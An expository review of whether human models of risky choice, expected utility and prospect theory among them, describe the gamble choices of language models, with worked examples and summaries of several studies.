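# Do human models of risky choice describe the decisions of language models?

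## Theories of human risky choice and what it would mean for a language model to share them

Large language models learn to produce text from a very large body of human writing. When people choose between risky options, they don't always pick the one with the best average payoff. For example, they buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which lose money on average. Psychologists and economists have measured these habits since the 1950s and have built formal theories of them. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that language models now negotiate for people and advise households on saving. Whether the models learned these habits along with the language therefore matters in practice. Most experiments on the question borrow their gambles and formulas from research on people.

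### Gambles and expected utility

A gamble, also called a lottery or prospect, is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an 80% chance of $4,000, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. Someone who goes by expected value would choose this gamble over a sure $3,000 because it pays $200 more on average, but people tend to take the sure $3,000.

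A chooser's risk attitude is its preference between a gamble and a sure amount equal to the gamble's expected value. A risk-averse chooser prefers the sure amount, a risk-seeking one prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral one is indifferent. Experimenters often measure risk attitude with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. If you would swap the gamble above for $2,500 but not for $2,400, your certainty equivalent is between those two amounts. That is less than the gamble's expected value of $3,200, so you are risk averse about this gamble.

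Expected utility theory accounts for such caution by way of the usefulness of money. Choosers maximise the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where u turns an amount of money into a utility. If u flattens out as the amounts grow, the fourth thousand dollars adds less than the first, and a sure sum gains on a gamble. With a square-root curve, for instance, the gamble scores 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6 and the sure $3,000 scores 54.8. Notice that nothing in this calculation is a dislike of risk as such. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, make the same point about tests of language models: a chooser may take the sure sum because she is risk averse or because she has no use for a large one, and economic models often fold the two into one parameter.

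The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes normative theories, about the choices people ought to make, from descriptive ones, about the choices they do make. Expected utility theory still has wide support as a normative theory, but early evidence counted against it as a descriptive one, above all a pair of problems from the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, people choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure million. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million.

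No utility curve allows both choices. Take 0.89·u($1m) away from each side of the first comparison, and preferring the sure million means

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from each side of the second comparison shows that preferring the chance at $5 million implies the opposite. Yet in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 17 of 29 subjects chose this way. One percentage point of probability seems to matter much more when it removes a certainty than when it reduces an 11% chance to 10%.

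### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe choices like these. Researchers today mostly use the version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). Unlike expected utility theory, it treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point (usually the status quo) rather than as states of final wealth, and it replaces each probability with a decision weight.

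The value function handles the outcomes:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses.

An exponent α below 1 means that each additional dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. The parameter lambda (λ) measures loss aversion, which is how much more weight a loss gets than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each of 25 graduate students' answers separately and found a median exponent of 0.88 and a median lambda of 2.25. The raw answers also show loss aversion. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger amount only if the win was at least $202.

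The weighting function handles the probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With gamma (γ) equal to 1, w(p) is just p. The median gamma was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and a gamma in that range inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. At 0.61 a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. (A gamma above 1 shrinks small probabilities instead, which is worth remembering when an estimate for a language model comes out at 2 or 3.)

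For a gamble with a single non-zero outcome, the overall value is w(p)·v(x). With several gains, the 1992 version weights each outcome by w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. In a gamble with a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, the $150 gets a weight of w(0.25), about 0.29, and the $50 gets the remaining 0.71. The same procedure applies separately to losses, starting from the worst outcome, and the gamble's overall value is the sum of the two totals. This avoids a problem with the 1979 version, which weighted each probability on its own and could therefore rank a plainly worse gamble above a better one.

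For the 80% chance of $4,000, an exponent of 0.88 gives a v(4,000) of about 1,478, and a gamma of 0.61 gives a w(0.8) of about 0.61. The gamble's value is therefore about 898, well below the 1,148 for the sure $3,000. In dollars, a chooser with these parameters values the gamble at about $2,270, some $930 below its expected value. Most of that gap comes from the probability weighting. With an unweighted probability of 0.8, the gamble's value would be 1,183, slightly above that of the sure amount.

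If both options are turned into losses, the choice is between an 80% chance of losing $4,000 and a sure loss of $3,000. Both values become negative and are multiplied by lambda, which is 2.25, so the gamble is worth about −2,021 and the sure loss −2,583. The preference reverses, and the chooser gambles. (With the separate gamma of 0.69 for losses, the gamble is worth −2,225, and the choice is the same.) Loss aversion does not cause this reversal, because lambda multiplies both values and so cannot change which is higher. It can do so only when a choice mixes gains with losses, as in the $202 bet.

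### The fourfold pattern

Risk preferences reverse again when probabilities are small. The table applies the 1992 medians to four standard choices, which Zhu, Yan and Griffiths also gave to a language model in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025). The last column shows the share of the 1992 students' choices that matched the prediction. These shares are based on all their gambles with a probability of at most 10% or at least 50%, not on these four specifically.

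| Choice | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure option | Predicted choice | Students in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000, or a sure $3,000 | 898 | 1,148 | sure gain | 88% risk averse |
| 5% chance of winning $100, or a sure $5 | 7.6 | 4.1 | gamble | 78% risk seeking |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000, or a sure loss of $3,000 | −2,225 | −2,583 | gamble | 87% risk seeking |
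| 5% chance of losing $100, or a sure loss of $5 | −14.4 | −9.3 | sure loss | 80% risk averse |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and they seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Buying a lottery ticket is an example of the second row, and buying insurance is an example of the fourth. Tversky and Kahneman found the whole pattern in 22 of their 25 subjects. The median subject valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. The median subject considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a sure loss of $84.

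The formulas are far from a perfect fit even for the students who supplied the data. With the median parameters, they value a 5% chance of $100 at about $10, while the students valued it at $14. The students were also inconsistent, and their valuations of the same gamble in two different sessions correlated at 0.55 on average. How a student treated likely gains barely predicted how the same student treated unlikely losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. A language model that was equally cautious about every gamble would therefore be less like a person.

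### From values to choices

As it stands, prospect theory ranks two options but has no room for a chooser who takes the sure amount seven times out of ten. Researchers usually bridge the gap with the logistic choice rule:

P(sure amount) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·Δ))

Here Δ is the value of the sure amount minus the value of the gamble. At Δ = 0 the two options are equally likely to be chosen, and as Δ grows the probability of choosing the sure amount approaches 1. The multiplier s represents decisiveness, which is how consistently a chooser picks the same option when the same question is repeated.

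Without the multiplier s, the rule's predictions depend on the units of money. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, write the rule for language models without s, which amounts to setting it to 1. In the worked example, Δ is about 250 in dollars, and the rule predicts a near-certain choice of the sure amount. In thousands of dollars, Δ is 0.57 and the predicted probability of that choice falls to 64%, even though the chooser is the same. An experimenter who wants to compare the decisiveness of people and models therefore has to estimate s, or at least keep the units fixed.

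For language models the rule has a second life. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws the next token with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ, the temperature, is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. If the only permitted answers are "A" and "B", the odds between them depend on the gap between their two logits divided by τ. That is the logistic choice rule, with 1/τ in the place of s. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 gives the favoured letter a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Buchanan and Foster prove the equivalence in general. For people, the logistic form is an assumption about noise that nobody can observe; for a model it is how the software draws the answer. Where a developer has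 published the model's internal parameters, researchers can read the logits off directly.

This result is easy to overinterpret because the same formula governs every token a model writes, including tokens that have nothing to do with preferences. A model will have a logit for "A" and a logit for "B" even if rewording the question would swap them. Buchanan and Foster state that stable preferences do not follow from the architecture, and they test for them separately.

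### Where human attitudes might enter a model, or leave it

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage could plausibly make its risk attitude more or less like people's. The first stage produces a base model, which only learns to predict the next token of text. Its training text includes accounts of people agonising over risky decisions, and *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that human-like risk preferences emerge from training on such accounts and from human feedback. But the text also includes statistics textbooks that work out expected values, and very likely articles that print the classic gambles with the percentages of people who chose each option. The next stage, instruction tuning, makes the model follow requests. If the people who judge its answers prefer prudent advice, the model may become cautious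 across the board, which matches the human pattern in only two of its four corners. If they reward correct answers, some human quirks may disappear. Some models are then trained further to work through problems, especially mathematical ones, before answering. Given a choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, such a reasoning model may simply multiply to find that the gamble has an expected value of $3,200. A conversational model, which is tuned for dialogue and answers without a long reasoning trace, has less opportunity to do that calculation.

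### Three claims about transfer

The claim that language models share human attitudes to risk can mean at least three things: that a model can predict what people choose, that its own choices show the same pattern as people's, or that the same process produces the model's choices and people's. Evidence for one of these may not support the next.

Prediction tests a model's knowledge of how people choose. The experimenter asks the model what most people would do and compares the answer with data from people. Wang and colleagues mention work of this kind by Binz and others in 2025, on whether one model can predict human behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks. A model fails the test if, for example, it predicts that most people would take the 80% chance of $4,000 because the expected value is higher. Accurate predictions don't show what the model itself would choose, just as an economist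 can know the fourfold pattern and still take the gamble.

The experimenter has to offer a model the gambles to find out about its own choices. An expected-value maximiser takes the gamble in the first row of the table and the sure loss in the third, while people tend to do the opposite in both. It is indifferent in the other two rows. A uniformly cautious model agrees with people in the first and fourth rows and disagrees in the second and third, so a test that used only likely gains would not distinguish it from people.

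Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a play currency) and sure amounts from 5 to 15, asking each question 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, close to the 7.5 that prospect theory gives with the 1992 median parameters for people. But expected utility theory with an exponent of about 0.71 also gives 7.57, without any probability weighting. Either theory can be fitted to the same result at a single probability, so distinguishing them requires gambles at several probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues list the restriction to even odds as a limitation. Later GPT models resembled people less. The certainty equivalent was 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk neutral, and they attribute the trend to newer models maximising expected value more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, however, remained more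 risk averse.

A match in the estimated parameters is even weaker evidence, because a fitting procedure will return a lambda and a gamma for any set of choices, including random ones. The estimates are meaningful only if the formulas also predict the choices well. Wang and colleagues found that for some models they do not, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that prospect theory predicts the choices of conversational models considerably less well than those of reasoning models.

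### Choices that no stable preference could produce

A chooser can depart from the human theories in a more basic way, by making choices that fit no ranking of gambles. Allais's subjects violated expected utility theory, but they may still have had stable preferences, which is why a better theory could describe them. One example of the more basic departure is a cycle, in which someone chooses gamble A over B, B over C, and C over A. Anyone who chooses this way will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original gamble and less money. Another example is choosing a 40% chance of $100 over a 50% chance of $100. A third is giving an answer that depends on which option the question lists first.

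Buchanan and Foster got a mixed result on these tests. The models they tested chose between investments, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies). The models almost never chose in cycles, and they reliably turned down an investment that was worse in both respects. They did much less well when something irrelevant changed. Moving an option to another position in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the other two. A third option can have this effect even though the token formula makes the odds between "A" and "B" depend only on their two logits, because adding an option changes the prompt, and the logits depend on the whole prompt.

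How damaging is that? The order in which the models ranked the investments mostly survived, and what moved was the strength of the preference. The instability therefore shows up in actual choices only when two options are nearly as good as each other. Unfortunately, that is where experimenters look when they measure a certainty equivalent. For Claude Opus 5, Mikaelson and colleagues report a shift of about 0.95 tokens depending on whether the sure amount or the gamble came first, and of about 1.46 depending on whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. Both shifts were zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so the largest ones mean the least stability.)

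Irrelevant changes to a problem can affect people's choices too. Tversky and Kahneman list framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to different choices, first among the facts that any adequate descriptive theory must explain. So instability alone does not make a model unlike a person. The comparison depends on which changes of wording alter the choice, and in which direction.

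### The same process

The remaining claim, about process, is the hardest to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a modest reading of expected utility theory, on which people choose as if they had utilities and degrees of belief, from a bolder one, on which they really have them and these states determine their choices. Prospect theory allows the same two readings. A language model could reproduce the entire fourfold pattern and satisfy only the modest reading.

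The model might, for instance, have learned from its training text that "most people chose the $3,000" tends to follow this problem, and answer accordingly. An experimenter could test for this by changing the amounts and probabilities to ones that don't appear in textbooks. If the pattern disappears, the model was repeating a known result. If it persists, recall becomes a less likely explanation, though something other than a distorted sense of probability could still be the cause. A written reasoning trace might also reveal how the model chose, for example if it calculates the expected values and then takes the sure amount because it "feels safer". Logits are of limited help because they measure how strongly a model leans towards "A" when it answers, but not how it arrived at that preference.

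For most practical purposes, the middle claim matters most. Someone who hands a decision to a model needs to know what it will choose, and a theory that predicts this well is useful whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to its terms. The theory need not be one developed for humans. Zhu and colleagues compared one small model's choices with the predictions of expected utility theory and prospect theory, and neither theory captured them even qualitatively. They concluded that models of human risky choice "may not be directly transferable to explaining LLM behavior" and suggested that researchers develop new descriptive frameworks for language models. Their conclusion rests on a single model and needs to be tested on others.

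## What language models know about how people gamble

The claim about prediction is the easiest of the three claims about transfer to test, because psychologists have already recorded people's choices between thousands of gambles. Models without special training predict these choices only moderately well, and their errors are not all in the same direction.

### Guessing strangers' choices

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. For each problem, at least 15 people each answered five times, and the dataset gives the share of answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems that stated every probability and gave participants feedback. They tested five models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, Anthropic's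 Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Each prompt described two "gambling machines" with their payoffs and probabilities. One version asked which machine a person would choose, another asked what percentage of people would choose each, and a third asked the model to choose for itself as a participant. The model either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the correlations for the first version. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

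| Model | With people's choices, immediate answer | With people's choices, step by step | With the higher expected value, immediate answer | With the higher expected value, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

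People's choices correlated with the higher expected value at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would choose the machine with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. People actually preferred that machine in about 74%, a figure that apparently counts the majority choice in each problem.

The immediate answers are noisier. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers to explain them. Prospect theory fit barely better than expected utility theory, because the fitted probability weighting was almost a straight line. The best fit came from a mixture in which GPT-4 Turbo usually used the probabilities as stated and sometimes ignored them. So its guesses reflected the diminishing utility of money but not human probability weighting.

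GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated more strongly with human choices when the prompt asked about a monkey (0.63) than when it described a man or woman of a given age (0.53 to 0.55).

The prompts may partly explain why the models seem to assume that people choose rationally. All of them state that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which could reasonably lead a model to calculate expected values. They also describe a bonus of 10% of the reward, or nothing if the reward is negative, so a loss costs the person nothing. Suppose the choice is between a sure $5 and an even chance of winning or losing $20. The sure $5 has the higher expected value, but it pays a bonus of only 50 cents, while the gamble pays $1 on average. If the participants were paid under the same rule, some of their choices that departed from expected value earned them a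 higher bonus on average.

The scoring also penalizes step-by-step answers harshly. If 60% of people choose machine A, a model that answers "A" correctly predicts the majority choice but misses the recorded share by 40 percentage points. Asking for percentages avoids this problem, but the answers still leaned towards expected value. GPT-4 Turbo's step-by-step percentages correlated at 0.62 with people's choices and at 0.85 with which machine had the higher expected value.

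Liu and colleagues did not collect people's predictions for these gambles, so their study does not show whether a person would have guessed better. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk neutral than they really were. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer how much someone liked a particular candy from the bags that person had chosen. GPT-4o's ranking of the evidence correlated at 0.97 with people's. They conclude that the models match people's expectations of one another more closely than people's actual behavior. Learning from text could plausibly produce this result, but the experiment does not trace it to the training data.

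### Imitating survey respondents

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), Song, Liu and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o1-mini, to answer as particular people. These people had responded to four transport surveys, each of which included nine or ten choices between lotteries. Song and colleagues gave the models each respondent's age, gender, education and income, had them make every choice three times, and kept the majority answer.

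They summarised the choices with a one-parameter version of expected utility theory:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

Someone with an r of 0 is risk neutral, and a higher r means more risk aversion. The table shows the average estimates. Song and colleagues tried Chinese prompts only for Hong Kong and Nanjing.

| City | Respondents | Real r | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
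|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | – | 0.802 | – |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

These differences are large. One of the Sydney lotteries offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, with an expected value of 10.25. Someone with the real respondents' average r would value it at about 7.3. The value falls to 5.6 with o1-mini's r and to 1.7 with GPT-4o's.

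GPT-4o was more risk averse than the real respondents in every city. So was o1-mini, except in Hong Kong, where it was less risk averse. The Hong Kong survey used the Sydney lotteries with all amounts multiplied by 100. This scaling doesn't change the choices of someone with this utility function, so the two cities are easy to compare. The real respondents were more risk averse in Hong Kong than in Sydney, and of the two models, only GPT-4o got the direction of that difference right.

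Switching to Chinese moved all four estimates further from the real ones. Most of the shifts were modest, but GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951. Song and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data is mostly English, but they did not test this explanation.

Whether GPT-4o reasons before it answers may explain why it followed expected value closely in one experiment and chose so cautiously in the other. Song and colleagues also told it to compare expected values, but they had it answer without writing out any reasoning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's immediate answers followed expected value only weakly too. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, had a lower r than GPT-4o in three of the four cities, which fits this explanation (in Dhaka the two models were statistically indistinguishable). But this is a guess, because the experiments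 also used different gambles and roles.

### Training a model to predict people

Special training gives much better predictions. A surprising example is Arithmetic-GPT, the model in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024). It has 10 million parameters (Llama 3 70B has 70 billion) and was trained only on a million computer-generated equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, the kind of calculation used to find an expected value. In the main version, the probabilities and amounts in the equations matched their frequencies in everyday life, with many probabilities near 0 or 1 and far more small amounts than large ones.

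Zhu and colleagues gave Arithmetic-GPT the expected-value calculation for each option in a choice between gambles and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally from an input. They then used these embeddings in a regression to predict how many people chose each option. Arithmetic-GPT itself never chose a gamble. On the choices13k problems without feedback, the regression explained 70.8% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory and 31.6% for the difference in expected value alone.

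That comparison favors the arithmetic model, because the regression could use 960 numbers per problem, while prospect theory has a handful of parameters. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the regression to 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest, the figure fell to 57.7%. An untrained copy of the network with random weights reached 33.1% on the same test. So much of the success comes from the regression and the numbers in the problem, and roughly 25 percentage points come from learning arithmetic. Training on evenly spread numbers gave 56.4%, so the everyday frequencies mattered little here.

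Zhu and colleagues also looked at how the network represented individual probabilities and amounts. When they reduced the embeddings to one dimension, the curves resembled those of prospect theory, with a gamma of 0.58 and a lambda of 1.4. If practice at calculating expected values can produce such curves, then finding them in a language model does not show that they came from human writing.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on human choices by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B (training it further) on a dataset called Psych-101. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Psych-101 contains 10 million responses from about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, each translated into ordinary language. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes the project but accepts that Centaur appears to predict some participants' decisions in the test data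 well. It argues that regularities hidden in the dataset may contribute to this success, so good predictions are not yet evidence that Centaur works like a human mind.

Fine-tuning helps even when the gambles contain no numbers. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 choices between options described only in words, for example as consistent but without any surprisingly high rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on all but 100 of the choices and tested it on those 100. Its predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 11 percentage points. An untuned model that made the choices itself was off by about 13, after a regression had adjusted its answers to the human data. Both predicted the more popular option 87% of the time, so an untuned model's choices can be a decent guide to people's for such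 gambles. On numerical gambles, the fine-tuned GPT-4o did slightly worse than a program that combines machine learning with a psychological theory.

### Why a good predictor may choose differently

Zhu and colleagues described gambles to Llama 3 70B in words and asked it to choose. The probabilities it gave to its two possible answers explained 14.2% of the variance in people's choices. When they instead fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the model's embeddings of the same descriptions, it explained 66.2%, or 54.0% on problems held back from the fitting. The embeddings therefore contained enough information for a regression fitted to human data to predict people's choices fairly well, although the model's own choices predicted them poorly.

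Centaur was trained to give the answer that a participant gave, so its predictions and its choices are the same. If it takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, that shows that the fine-tuning worked, but it doesn't show whether Llama 3.1, the model it was fine-tuned from, had already learned the preference from ordinary text. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer Llama the gamble before the fine-tuning.

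A model's predictions of people's choices can closely match its own choices without either being human-like. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose for itself, reasoning step by step, its choices correlated at 0.93 with which option had the higher expected value. The correlation was almost the same for its predictions of other people's choices. Both its choices and its predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's real choices.

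### Simulated travellers

In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5 does reproduce human biases. They had it play 3,000 travellers choosing between two routes with the same average travel time. In five gain cases, the traveller would arrive within the time limit on either route, and arriving earlier counted as a gain. In five loss cases, the traveller could arrive on time or late, but not early. Between 63% and 68% of travellers chose the steadier route in the gain cases, but only 25% to 48% did in the loss cases, which is the pattern people show when outcomes are likely.

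Much of the caution was written into the instructions. Han and colleagues created ten profiles, with 300 travellers each, and gave every profile a risk preference. For example, they described the retired worker as averse to variable travel times and the vlogger as someone who embraces uncertainty to save time. Their decision rules also specified how risk attitudes should affect the choice. In the gain cases, three of the profiles always took the steadier route and two never did, so the overall share taking that route depends on the mix of profiles. Without the two risk-seeking profiles, it would rise from 66% to 82%.

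The shift between gains and losses is more interesting because the same profiles appear in both sets of cases. The retired workers took the steadier route in every gain case, but only 17% did so in the last loss case. Han and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices and interpret the resulting lambda of 1.43 as loss aversion. But they estimated lambda only from cases in which every outcome was on time or late. In those cases, lambda multiplies the value of both routes, and in a logistic choice rule without a separate decisiveness parameter, it acts as one. The 1.43 could simply reflect how consistently the travellers chose.

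The estimates resemble human ones. An earlier experiment with real respondents gave a lambda of 1.51 and similar exponents, and Han and colleagues predicted those respondents' choices about as well with GPT-5's parameters as with the respondents' own. That may be enough for simulating plausible traffic. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 has human risk attitudes when nobody assigns it any, because every simulated traveller had a profile.

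Another, simpler explanation for the shift is that the riskier route had the better chance of arriving on time in all five loss cases. Its chance was 80% against 70% in the first case, and 30% against zero in the last. A traveller who cared only about the deadline would choose it every time, even with no special attitude to losses. Han and colleagues mention the zero chance when they explain the retired workers' behaviour, but the riskier route had the same kind of advantage in the other four cases. Testing a loss case in which the steadier route was more likely to be on time would separate the two explanations.

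## One small model mapped over all three-outcome gambles

Unlike the simulated travellers, the model in Zhu and colleagues' 2025 steering experiment had no assigned risk preference. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, thousands of choices between gambles paying $0, $50 or $100. They used its answers to map its preferences over all possible gambles with those payoffs. The map did not resemble the predictions of either expected utility theory or prospect theory.

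### The probability triangle

Two numbers describe any gamble over $0, $50 and $100. They are the chance of $0, called x, and the chance of $100, called y, since the chance of $50 must then be 1 − x − y. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, the possible gambles fill a right-angled triangle. Its corners are the sure amounts, with $50 at the bottom left, $0 at the bottom right and $100 at the top. Economists call it the Marschak–Machina triangle and use it to distinguish between theories of risky choice.

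They do this with indifference curves, which join gambles that a chooser finds equally good. In expected utility theory, an indifference curve consists of the points where

y·u(100) + (1 − x − y)·u(50) + x·u(0)

has the same value. Its slope is

(u(50) − u(0)) / (u(100) − u(50)).

Neither x nor y appears in the slope, so the curves are straight, parallel lines. A risk-neutral chooser's lines have a slope of 1, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting $100 offsets a one-point increase in the chance of getting nothing. With a square-root utility curve, offsetting it takes an increase of about 2.4 points, so steeper lines mean more caution.

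In prospect theory the slope also depends on the weighting function, so it changes from place to place. Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting curves as fanning out. For example, someone might choose between a sure $50 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $100, an 85% chance of $50 and a 5% chance of nothing. If an 85% chance of $50 is replaced with an 85% chance of nothing in both options, the choice is between a 15% chance of $50 and a 10% chance of $100. The table gives the values under a square-root utility curve and under prospect theory with Zhu and colleagues' parameters (an exponent of 0.88 and a gamma of 0.52).

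| Theory | Sure $50 | 10% $100, 85% $50, 5% nothing | 15% chance of $50 | 10% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 7.07 | 7.01 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Prospect theory | 31.3 | 27.2 | 7.1 | 11.3 |

Expected utility theory favours the safer option in both choices. With a different utility curve it could favour the riskier option in both, but it can't favour the safer option in one and the riskier option in the other. Prospect theory does, because its indifference curves are steep near the sure $50 and flatter near the $0 corner. The two choices are Allais's pair of problems with smaller prizes.

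### Drawing the map from choices

The sampling method comes from Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, who used it in 2007 to find out what people expect a giraffe or a farmed fish to look like. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of techniques for sampling from a distribution step by step, where each sample depends only on the one before. In the version for Gemma, the steps are:

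1. The model sees two gambles, labelled A and B, and has to answer with one letter and no explanation.
2. The gamble it chose stays, and the other one is discarded.
3. The computer draws a new gamble, with every point in the triangle equally likely, and shows it next to the winner in a random order.
4. The model chooses again. The prompt contains no record of its earlier choices.

The winner of each round counts as one sample. Zhu and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds and smoothed the samples into a density, which is high where winners were common.

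The density measures preference if the model's choices follow a particular rule, known as the Barker acceptance function:

P(new gamble wins) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(current))

Here π is the density. If the new gamble has density 1 and the current one has density 2, the new one is chosen 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of the time. If the roles are reversed, the new one is chosen two thirds of the time. When the chain spends twice as long at the higher-density gamble, it switches equally often in each direction (2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3), so the proportions remain stable. In the long run, the time spent at each gamble is proportional to its density.

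This is the logistic choice rule again, with the logarithm of a gamble's density standing for its value multiplied by decisiveness. Gambles with equal density therefore have equal value, so the contour lines on the map are the model's indifference curves. Expected utility theory predicts straight, parallel contours for any utility curve.

A more decisive chooser produces a map with more contrast. Sanborn and Griffiths show that the method recovers the density only up to an unknown exponent. With an exponent of 3, a chooser would pick a gamble with a density of 1 over one with a density of 2 only a ninth of the time. The exponent changes the shading but not the shape of the contours, so two maps can look different even if the choosers have the same preferences.

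### How strong is the mismatch?

Zhu and colleagues compared the maps only by eye. They didn't fit either theory to the 3,000 choices or measure the size of the mismatch.

If Gemma's contours really aren't straight and parallel, expected utility theory can't fit them with any utility curve. Prospect theory, however, produces a different map for each exponent and gamma, and Zhu and colleagues show only one. Their parameters are close to human estimates, so the comparison is evidence that Gemma doesn't choose as prospect theory predicts a typical person would. The same formulas might still fit Gemma well with other parameters. The comparison also doesn't test loss aversion, because the triangle contains no losses.

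The map may also be too rough to settle the matter. If Gemma clearly preferred better gambles, the chain would have spent little time near the $0 corner, where prospect theory's switch in the table happens. Prospect theory's curves also bend most near the edges of the triangle, where a probability is close to 0 or 1, and smoothing can hide this bending. Running simulated choosers that follow each theory through the same 3,000 rounds would help show whether their maps differ as much as the theories predict.

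Sanborn and Griffiths did a check of this kind with people. They trained participants on fish whose heights followed a known distribution, then tried to recover that distribution from the participants' choices. The recovered averages were close to the true ones, but the recovered spread tended to be too large. Each participant produced three chains from different starting points, and Sanborn and Griffiths excluded people whose chains never crossed, because those chains had not converged. Zhu and colleagues describe a single chain for Gemma.

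#### Does Gemma have a stable preference to map?

The procedure produces a map even for a model that ignores the gambles. A model that always answered "A" would accept half of the new gambles, because the order is random, and its map would be flat. A model only somewhat biased towards "A" would get a map with too little contrast. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one region of the triangle, but the bias still affects the choices, so the acceptance rule no longer holds exactly. An experimenter could check for this bias by showing each pair in both orders and seeing how often the answer changes.

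There is some evidence that the map depends on the question. Zhu and colleagues also asked Gemma for its certainty equivalents, telling it to imagine that it had $100 and state the most it would pay to play each gamble. These answers gave a much coarser map, which they call a stark contrast with the first. A chooser with one stable ranking of gambles should produce the same contours with either question.

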